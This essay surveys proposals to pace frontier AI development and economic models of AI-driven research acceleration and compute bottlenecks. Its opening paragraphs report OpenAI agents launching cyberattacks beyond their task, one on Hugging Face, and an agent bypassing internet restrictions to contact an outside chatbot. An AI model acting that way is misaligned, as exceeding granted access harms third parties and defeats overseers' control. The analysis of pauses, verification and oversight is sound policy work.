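OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task, including one on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little more than two weeks before giving the model to a limited set of users, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. OpenAI describes a narrower pause in its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). It says it paused reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for deployment and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

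A second pause followed in September. An agent in a training run bypassed restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

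A training pause can delay the next model and everything that depends on it, whereas a shelved release delays only customers' access if the company keeps using the model internally. Two weeks is a small part of the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6. The September pause could matter more, because OpenAI tied its end to additional safeguards rather than a date.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*). In a sequel published on 30 November (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), he still called a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits,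 outside evaluators inside each company, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its successors without people), and pacing of the most advanced models generally.

The plan contains three waits, at different points in the cycle:

- Anthropic has moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if its security and alignment work is not ready. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this.
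- After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to make future models more capable. Research on safety, alignment and security is exempt.
- Amodei wants the law to require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days at every leading company, with a qualified agency able to extend it.

The first wait probably sets Anthropic's progress back by less than six weeks, because its researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime and use the improvements in the later run. If chips and methods double in effectiveness every six months, a run of the same length that starts six weeks later achieves about 17% more, so the model should be somewhat better.

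The 14-day wait would make little difference to a cycle of seven and a half months. It would matter more as the other steps got shorter, because no generation can take less time than the wait. If AI could train and test a successor instantly, and each generation doubled capability, a 14-day wait would allow about 26 generations a year, a 67-million-fold gain. A 60-day wait would allow six generations, a 64-fold gain, and a 90-day wait would allow four, a 16-fold gain. Even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on the next generation immediately, as Amodei has argued according to The Straits Times, but only the longer waits would slow a fully automated cycle very much.

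A 90-day wait would already have mattered in 2026. If Anthropic finished Model 2 at the end of July, it could not have used the model for capability research until late October, by which time it had trained two more. Testing could take place during the wait, so not all of the 90 days would be extra time, and the company could continue its research with older models. How much the wait slows a company depends on how much better the new model is at research, so the delay would be greatest when the feedback from AI is strongest.

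Some critics think this is far too little. Representative Greg Casar wants a law that bans AI too powerful for people to control, and AI safety experts argued that Amodei's proposal would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A minimum wait limits how often new models can contribute but not how much more capable each one is. Amodei's fifth element partly fills this gap by making companies meet safety thresholds before they advance further.

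### Checking the waits

Outsiders cannot easily confirm that a company has delayed a training run. As Tech Trenches pointed out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the run begin. The best public evidence is Anthropic's statement, in its share prospectus of 26 October, that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month. Anthropic could face legal penalties for a false statement in the prospectus, so even Tech Trenches believes that it changed its schedule in some way.

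The 14-day rule is harder to check, because Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research. If researchers use the new model to find out why it makes mistakes in long calculations, for example, the results might make it both safer and more capable. Tech Trenches complained that Amodei does not commit anyone to checking the 14 days or publishing a record of what the new model did during them.

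Amodei proposes putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access like that of employees. The Indian Express quoted him in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* as saying that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. He also accepts that voluntary rules are not enough, and gives this as a reason for legislation. Forethought similarly suggested in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* that a responsible third party should sign off on any decision to improve AI capabilities rapidly, so that each laboratory has some assurance about the others.

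Evaluators' access has fallen short so far. In response to the second essay, thezvi wrote that companies are letting evaluators in but not showing them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. Similarly, when METR investigated Anthropic, the company denied a small number of its data requests and removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

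I think waits should be easier to verify than most of what METR studied. To check the 14-day wait, an evaluator needs to know when training ended and which computing jobs used the new model afterwards. That record would reveal much less about Anthropic's methods than an explanation of why its models are improving would. The evaluator would still have to judge whether each job was really safety research, and would need a way to confirm that the record was complete.

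### Rivals that do not wait

Even a pause that everyone can verify may be pointless if competitors carry on, as Anthropic has argued. In February 2026 it dropped a promise to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Fortune (2026) reported that in June the company supported a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes such an agreement as an extremely complex form of arms control.

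The new delay goes further than the June position because it does not depend on anyone else. Freedom Bunker reported that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Amodei replies to the objection about rivals that a law would bind every leading American company equally, and that good practices spread through competition for staff. In his second essay he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators gives this some support, but evaluators reduce a company's lead much less than a delay does. OpenAI also published a statement on keeping people in control of AI on the day of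 Amodei's second essay, and according to Tech Trenches it contained no timeline and no means of enforcement.

China is a harder problem because an American law would not bind its companies. The first responses to Amodei's September proposal were discouraging in both countries. President Trump refused a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

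Amodei estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by no more than six to twelve months in most cases. If each generation's 90-day wait shortened that lead by 90 days, two to four generations would eliminate it. Each wait should shorten the lead by less than that, for the reasons above, and Amodei wants to protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. Chinese companies could also get part of the benefit of faster American generations by stealing model weights, which the security work during Anthropic's delay is meant to prevent.

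## AI research done by AI, against diminishing returns

How much each new AI model speeds up work on the next depends on two opposing effects. Better AI supplies more research labour, but each further improvement takes more labour to find because researchers have already made the easier discoveries.

The interaction between AI research and diminishing returns is simplest in the software loop, where AI improves algorithms, data and training methods while the stock of chips stays the same. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month. A company starts with one researcher and needs two papers to double its software's efficiency, so after two months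 it has two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows because the work triples with each doubling while the number of researchers only doubles.

If each doubling took only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the intervals would shrink instead, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

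The real workforce would be much larger. Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips needed to train a leading model in 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that this number would reach many millions within a few years. But the copies might work inefficiently at first. If each copy needed thousands of seconds to do what a human expert does in one, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

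### The condition for acceleration

Economists who study research often use an equation of this form:

growth rate of A = c × Lᵐ ÷ Aᵇ

Here A is the efficiency of software, L is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. The exponent m measures how much extra labour helps. If m is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but m is usually lower because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to share chips. The exponent b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Economists call this a semi-endogenous growth model because research drives progress, but progress slows unless the research workforce keeps growing.

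If the workforce grows at a steady rate, progress can only be steady when Lᵐ grows as fast as Aᵇ. A then doubles m ÷ b times whenever L doubles. This ratio is the returns parameter, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. (The definition uses cumulative effort, but in a steadily growing workforce, cumulative effort doubles as often as the workforce does.)

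When AI does all the research, L rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(m − b). Multiplying by A gives the rate of improvement:

rate of improvement = k × A^(1 + m − b)

This is the power equation for shrinking intervals, with a growth exponent p of 1 + m − b. So p is above 1 exactly when m is greater than b, which is also when r is above 1.

For example, suppose that m is 1 and that a company's first 100 AI researchers take a month to double the efficiency of its software. The table shows how many researcher-months of work each doubling requires and how long it takes.

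| Doubling | AI researchers | Work if r = 0.7 | Months if r = 0.7 | Work if r = 1.2 | Months if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 200 | 269 | 1.3 | 178 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 400 | 725 | 1.8 | 317 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 800 | 1,950 | 2.4 | 566 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 5,250 | 3.3 | 1,008 | 0.6 |

With r at 0.7, the software becomes 32 times as efficient in just under ten months, but the next 32-fold gain takes more than three and a half years. With r at 1.2, the first 32-fold gain takes four months, the next takes a little over two, and efficiency would become infinite after about nine months if nothing else intervened.

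The two cases are much closer together when extra labour helps less. If m is 0.3, the first 32-fold gain takes about six months with r at 0.7 and 4.7 months with r at 1.2. So r determines whether progress eventually speeds up or slows down, but over the first few doublings it can matter less than the speed of progress when AI took over the research. Eth and Davidson note that even an r of 0.7 could bring about a year of progress at roughly the pace of 2025, with AI already good enough to do all the research.

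### Estimates of r from past research

People already do software research, so r can in principle be estimated before AI takes over that research, by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. Eth and Davidson collect estimates for several fields, most of them from Epoch AI.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
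| Reinforcement learning, by the amount of data needed | 1.6 |
| Solving logical formulas | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant of these, though its estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, which allows for both slowing and accelerating progress. A preliminary Epoch analysis suggested that r for language models was at least as high. The figure for algorithms in general is much less reliable. It comes from dividing a 28% yearly gain in efficiency by 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, although most programmers don't work on better algorithms.

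Eth and Davidson then raise the estimates for two reasons. Better training methods can be combined with better ways of running a finished model, and some improvements give models new abilities instead of making them more efficient. Accounting for each of these might double r, and their best guess is between 1 and 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 if the stock of chips is fixed, because growing computing power may have made many past discoveries possible.

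These figures also assume that adding AI researchers will help about as much as adding human ones did. That may be too optimistic, because copies of one model could produce the same ideas more often than different people do. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that repetition and loss increase as a developer applies more computing power and AI agents to a problem. This would lower both m and r in the equation.

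### From r to a forecast

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, turns such estimates into probabilities. Davidson and Houlden start with AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold the number of chips constant and assume nobody pauses the work to check its safety.

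They start from the image-recognition estimate and adjust r five times:

| Adjustment | r after it |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after pretraining | 4 |
| Chips for experiments stop increasing | 3 |
| Researchers can't look for new methods on ever-larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Developers use up more of the easy improvements by 2030 | 1.2 |

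Several of these steps could move the result across the critical value of 1. The first adjustment comes from small machine-learning experiments, which suggest multiplying by about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. Without it, the final r would be 0.6. The fourth comes from comparing two estimates of how long image recognition took to double in efficiency, 9 months and 16 months. Without it, the final r would be 2.1.

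Davidson and Houlden allow for this by drawing r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, so r has about a 60% chance of starting above 1.

The second main input is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first AI able to automate all AI research takes 10²⁸ calculations, compared with perhaps 10²⁴ for a human brain's lifetime of learning. Allowing for uncertainty in both numbers, they estimate that AI training could become 100 to a million times more efficient before it matched human learning. They add a further 10,000-fold to 10-billion-fold gain because people see little data, spend much of their time on irrelevant subjects and have brains that evolved under tight physical constraints.

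The total is 6 to 16 factors of ten, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. This far exceeds any gain on record. The largest one cited, from Epoch, is a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2.

In the simulation, r falls steadily and reaches zero at the limit. If it starts at 1.2, it drops to 1 when software has covered a sixth of the distance to the limit, measured in doublings, and progress slows from then on.

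The last important input is how much faster software progress becomes when AI first takes over the research. In one survey, five researchers expected AI progress as a whole to become between 2 and 20 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32 for software, with a median of 8. These speed-ups are much smaller than the 900-fold increase in labour because the added researchers would still share the same chips and would often duplicate one another's work. Davidson and Houlden take the recent doubling time of software to be three months, so the first doubling after automation would take about 11 days at the median.

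The simulation gives these probabilities:

| Amount of progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

A year of progress here includes gains from both more chips and better software. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to each, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvements. Ten years of progress in one year is much less likely because it usually requires both a high r and a distant limit. They think 30 years of progress in one year would need a radically new approach to AI.

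Much of the 57% comes from the assumed initial speed-up. If software progress became more than six times as fast and stayed at that speed without feedback, it would still fit three years of progress into one. The chance of drawing a speed-up above six from the assumed range is about 60%. Feedback matters more over four months, where a constant speed would give about a 21% chance of three years' progress, compared with 41% in the simulation. The 57% figure for one year therefore depends mostly on a guess about how useful a very large AI workforce would be with a fixed number of chips.

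Davidson and Houlden describe their inputs as "garbage in, garbage out" and say that readers should take at most one significant figure seriously, so 57% should be read as "about 60%". In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection to such calculations. Researchers don't yet understand how much greater intelligence adds to research, or how AI and human researchers differ, so it is not clear that the equation has the right form. More careful estimates of its exponents would not fix that.

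### Training each new model from scratch

A better algorithm that needs a new pretraining run can't speed up research until the run is finished. As software progress accelerates, the runs have to get shorter too, or they will delay further progress.

Davidson studied this delay in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. He compared how long the acceleration would last with and without retraining:

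| Length of first training run | Effect of retraining | Total length of the acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | about twice as long | more than 7 months |
| 100 days | about three times as long | more than 10 months |

Davidson found shorter totals only with very extreme inputs. The 100-day case is closer to current practice, since training a leading model has recently taken about three months.

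Retraining delays the acceleration but does not stop it, because developers can use some of their software improvements to shorten the next run. In an example from Eth and Davidson, training efficiency improves 30-fold after a two-month run. The developer could use a factor of three from that gain to cut the next run to about 20 days, and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model. Developers might also avoid some new runs by giving existing models further training or better tools.

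Improvements used to save time don't make the model better. Davidson and Houlden estimate that, when progress is accelerating, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Halving the length of training uses up one more doubling, so the pace doubles after about six doublings instead. This change barely affects their estimate of the chance of three years' progress in one year.

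That seems to conflict with the two- or threefold delay in Davidson's note, but the starting points differ. If progress accelerated gradually, training runs would already be very short by the time it became extremely fast. The note starts with extremely fast progress and runs that still take 30 or 100 days. If AI takes over research suddenly, while developers still use runs of several months, the larger delay is more realistic.

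Even so, growth runs away only if the intervals between AI generations meet the Zeno condition from *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. They can't meet it if setting up and checking each model always takes some minimum time.

### How strong the loop was in 2026

Forethought's forecasts begin after AI has taken over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the loop could already sustain its own acceleration in 2026, without more people or chips. They multiply three quantities:

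- **The return to research**, which is how fast algorithmic efficiency grows compared with research effort. They estimate that efficiency has tripled each year. Staff and chips for experiments have also roughly tripled, so this quantity is about 1.
- **The effect of better AI on research**, which is the percentage rise in research productivity for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
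- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI.

The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1. With these values, each ECI point must raise research productivity by about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. At that time, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives the loop a strength of 0.56. At that strength, a doubling of efficiency raises research productivity by about 48%, less than the required 100%.

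Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is very likely too high. It also applies only to people's own work, and research needs chips for experiments as well.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, was more sceptical in a September 2026 post on the blog Noahpinion. He estimated that the loop would need to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a little less than twice as strong. He still expects AI to progress very rapidly compared with almost any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

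Naam points to OpenAI's records of its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to about 15 minutes, and the July results were no better than the average. On METR's coding tests, Mythos Preview reached 80% on tasks of about three hours. Naam acknowledges that the tasks differ, but the gap suggests that benchmarks overstate how well AI can do research by itself.

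These records are better evidence about full automation than about how strong the loop is now. If an engineer corrects a model once and still finishes in half the usual time, the model has failed to work unaided but has doubled the engineer's speed. The records also end before OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September.

### The inputs behind the disagreement

Cunningham and colleagues' formula shows how much each input matters. They cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, instead of threefold, if improvements made after pretraining are counted. The table combines these figures, assuming that each productivity gain came from the same 16 ECI points.

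| Gain in research productivity | Loop strength if efficiency triples each year | Loop strength if efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

If the loop has to become 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, its present strength is between 0.1 and 0.2. Only the smallest productivity gain, combined with the slower growth in efficiency, gives a strength that low. Two high estimates together imply that the loop already sustains itself, but both would have to be right, and the fourfold gain is probably wrong. The loop therefore most likely had a strength below 1 when Cunningham and colleagues wrote, though how far below is much less certain.

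The average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. If AI doubled research productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last 4, the average gain would still be 9% per point, but over the last 4 points it would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the effect is increasing, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

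Full automation would raise the loop's strength further, because people would no longer limit how much work AI could do. Davidson and Houlden treat doubling training efficiency as equivalent to quadrupling the number of AI researchers. They give labour and chips equal weight in research, so quadrupling labour with the same chips doubles research effort. If the return to research is 1, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, the loop has a strength of exactly 1. Forethought's optimism is therefore compatible with the weak loop of 2026, but these figures put even a fully automated loop on the borderline.

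The loop could also cross the threshold for a while and then fall back, a burst of progress that Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If two stages of training each use half of the computing, and AI makes one a thousand times more efficient but can't improve the other, training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a computer can check the result with little computation, as it can when Claude makes a piece of code run faster. A better design for a whole model is harder to check because someone has to train the model first.

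For the same reason, AI might become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work. If so, a measured speedup in AI research would be little help in predicting how soon AI could run a factory or a hospital.

### What newer evidence changes

OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. This suggests that AI has become much more useful to its researchers, but it also means the company is putting more into research. If research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the same growth in efficiency implies a lower return on that effort.

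In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. This makes a stronger feedback loop more plausible, but it does not show how strong the loop is, because a company can also speed up by adding chips and staff. A useful estimate would need the productivity gain from each new model and the growth in research spending over the same period.

AI companies could supply much of this evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models. The most direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress, but this would be expensive. A cheaper version would use AI labour in place of human labour. It would be cheaper still for a company to ask its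 research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as many chips, or both.

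## Limits from computing power, experiments and data

AI research needs chips as well as ideas. If AI made research labour almost unlimited while the stock of chips stayed the same, progress would speed up only as far as the extra labour could substitute for computing power.

AI research uses chips to run the AI researchers, carry out their experiments and train the finished models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only the chips that run the researchers, and leaves open whether a shortage of chips for experiments or training could prevent an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues treat all three uses of chips, along with human labour and data, as possible bottlenecks.

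### How far labour can replace chips

Economists use a number, the elasticity of substitution (σ), to describe how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The higher σ is, the better one input can make up for a shortage of the other. The usual formula is:

research effort = [a × C^q + (1 − a) × L^q]^(1/q), where q = 1 − 1/σ

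Here C is computing power, L is research labour and a, which lies between 0 and 1, is the weight of computing power. Both inputs start at 1, so research effort also starts at 1.

Suppose the weights are equal, so a is ½, and computing power stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, then q is −1 and the formula becomes 1 ÷ (½ + ½ ÷ L). As L grows without limit, ½ ÷ L approaches zero and research effort approaches 1 ÷ ½, or 2, so no amount of labour can more than double it. If σ is 0.8, then q is −¼ and the limit is ½ to the power −4, or 16. There is no limit if σ is 1, when the formula becomes the square root of C × L, or if σ is above 1.

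| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | A million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | about 250,000 | no limit |

Whether σ is 0.8 or 1 makes little difference with ten times the labour, but about a seventyfold difference with a million times the labour.

The limits also depend on the weight given to labour, which should be higher if a company has plenty of chips but few good researchers. With a weight of 0.8 on labour, the limits rise from 2 to 5 and from 16 to 625.

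The software loop also cannot accelerate for long if research effort is limited, because ideas keep getting harder to find and extra labour no longer makes up for it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if σ is below 1, a runaway loop on fixed chips requires improvements to get easier as they accumulate. In that case, a fixed team of people could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. If σ is above 1, the outcome depends on the returns parameter r.

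### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research from the choices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year between 2014 and 2024, and includes its staff numbers, wages, computing power and the price of renting chips.

Over that decade, computing became much cheaper relative to wages. The more a company increases its computing power per employee in response, the higher its σ. If wages double relative to the price of computing, a company with a σ of 1 uses twice as much computing power per employee, and one with a σ of 2 uses four times as much. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which implies about six times as much computing power per employee. On this evidence, labour easily replaces computing power, and research effort has no limit.

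Another version of the analysis replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though chips got cheaper. The estimated elasticity, σ, fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

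The data on research computing are too weak to support a firm conclusion. A press report put OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 at a third of its spending on training, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and every year. This assumption holds the number of near-full-scale experiments constant, so the data can't show how companies respond when that number changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong for this reason.

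The higher estimate is also uncertain. It drops to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 if computing prices are calculated differently. With equal weights, a value of 0.89 would limit the speed-up to roughly 300-fold, though the margin of error easily includes 1.

### Whether small experiments are enough

The two estimates differ because they rest on different assumptions about how large an experiment has to be. If a company uses a third as much computing power on experiments as on training its main model, it can't run even one full-size experiment, but it can run 33 at 1% of full size or 333 at 0.1%. If the small experiments reliably predict what will happen at full size, better planning and analysis can get much more out of the same chips.

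More efficient algorithms don't remove the shortage of full-size experiments. They reduce the computing power needed for an experiment of a given quality, but they also let a company train a better main model with the same chips, so the standard for "full size" rises just as fast.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace that gain to particular inventions. They took a small modern model, swapped its components one at a time for older ones, and measured how much more computing power it needed to predict text equally well. Most of the newer components individually improved efficiency less than twofold. All the tested changes together improved it 7.9-fold, although multiplying their separate effects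 would give 21.7.

The rest of the gain appeared only when the researchers varied the size of the models. They compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach an easy target for predicting text, and about a 29th to reach a harder one. If that trend continued up to the training runs of 2023, the transformer would have been about 350 times as efficient as the LSTM.

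A better rule for dividing computing power between larger models and more training text brought a further 3.7-fold gain at that scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for.

This matters for a loop with fixed chips in two ways. A very valuable invention may look unimpressive in a small test, or even make a small model worse, so researchers who can't run large experiments could discard it. Some past progress may also have come from larger training runs rather than new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of models trained with more computing power each year. Its algorithms seem to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but don't improve at all when compared with an ordinary transformer.

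Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that r would halve if algorithms improved only half as fast with constant training compute, and that this "could very plausibly block" a software explosion. Davidson and Houlden's median r would fall from 1.2 to 0.6. However, they had already cut r by nearly half because researchers could no longer look for methods on ever-larger hardware, so halving it again may partly count the same effect twice.

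Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters to models thousands of times larger. They also left out reinforcement learning and everything invented after 2023. Their method gives some support to the opposing view, because they detected the transformer's growing advantage by comparing small models of several sizes. But they already knew that the transformer was the better design, whereas researchers testing a thousand new ideas would have to identify the best one from an equally faint trend.

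### Getting more from the same chips

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that abundant AI labour would use chips much better than people do. AI researchers could plan each experiment more carefully, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and rewrite code to run faster. In one early example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%.

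Economists' estimates for other industries are less encouraging. In American manufacturing σ is about 0.7, which with equal weights limits the speed-up to about fivefold. Forethought gives a wider range of estimates, which imply limits between twofold and a hundredfold, but doubts that they apply to AI research. Most of the estimates come from settings where the amount of labour per machine varied only about twofold, while an AI workforce could grow by many factors of ten. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. In one survey, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

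Forethought also points out that, for ten years, training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips. The world could therefore run fewer and fewer near-full-scale experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against a σ near zero. The work of Gundlach and colleagues weakens it, however, because the larger training runs could have produced much of the improvement.

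Forethought's best guess is a σ between about 0.83 and 1, which with equal weights allows at least a 32-fold speed-up. Chips would then become a serious constraint only late in an explosion. It gives a 10–40% chance that better software alone could do the work of 100,000 times as much training compute within a year. (METR found no clear bottleneck at Anthropic in 2026, but people still did much of the research there.)

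More chips would not remove every delay. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) describes a robot factory that can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers it hires. The engineers have to find an improvement, install it and test it before they can plan the next one. Calculations in a training run likewise have to wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can divide the work without repeating it.

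The standard equation for research leaves this out, because it assumes that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell adds a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once, which rises as tools for coordination improve. The ceiling makes no difference if it rises as fast as the workforce grows. If it rises more slowly, the explosion takes longer, and if it rises too slowly, progress speeds up but doesn't keep accelerating. Past estimates of r can't show which of these will happen. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

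### Data that takes time to collect

Some apparent progress in algorithms comes from better data. For Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author trained small models using different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. The newest text made training 12 times as efficient as the oldest text did, while the newest recipe made it only 3.7 times as efficient as the oldest recipe did. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that better data may account for most measured software progress.

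Most of these collections are selections from the same archive of web pages, and developers can refine a fixed archive only up to a point. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade, but they think AI may be able to generate good data itself. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, says AI could also help choose text faster by training small models on different selections and keeping the selection that works best.

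Better selection does not help with skills nobody has written down. Tom Reed, a former AI governance researcher, argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that AI gets good at whatever it can practise, and that for most jobs the practice material doesn't exist. Code is an exception because the text is the work itself, whereas a politician's biography doesn't record the thousands of small decisions that won an election.

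Reed doubts that AI could simulate the missing material. To learn whether customers want a product, someone has to offer it to them. Tests inside a data centre can also reward the wrong thing. On one popular programming test, the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that an automatic grader accepted.

Some of the skills needed to build AI are also of this kind, such as judging research ideas, running huge computing centres and making chips. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Reed imagines every employee of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. He expects developers would need months of recordings to begin, fail at their first attempt, and then need more time to learn how to use this new kind of data. Such delays could spread an AI take-off over several more years. Experts are also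 scarce. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training tasks for AI developers, told Transformer that the number of top security testers available to hire is limited.

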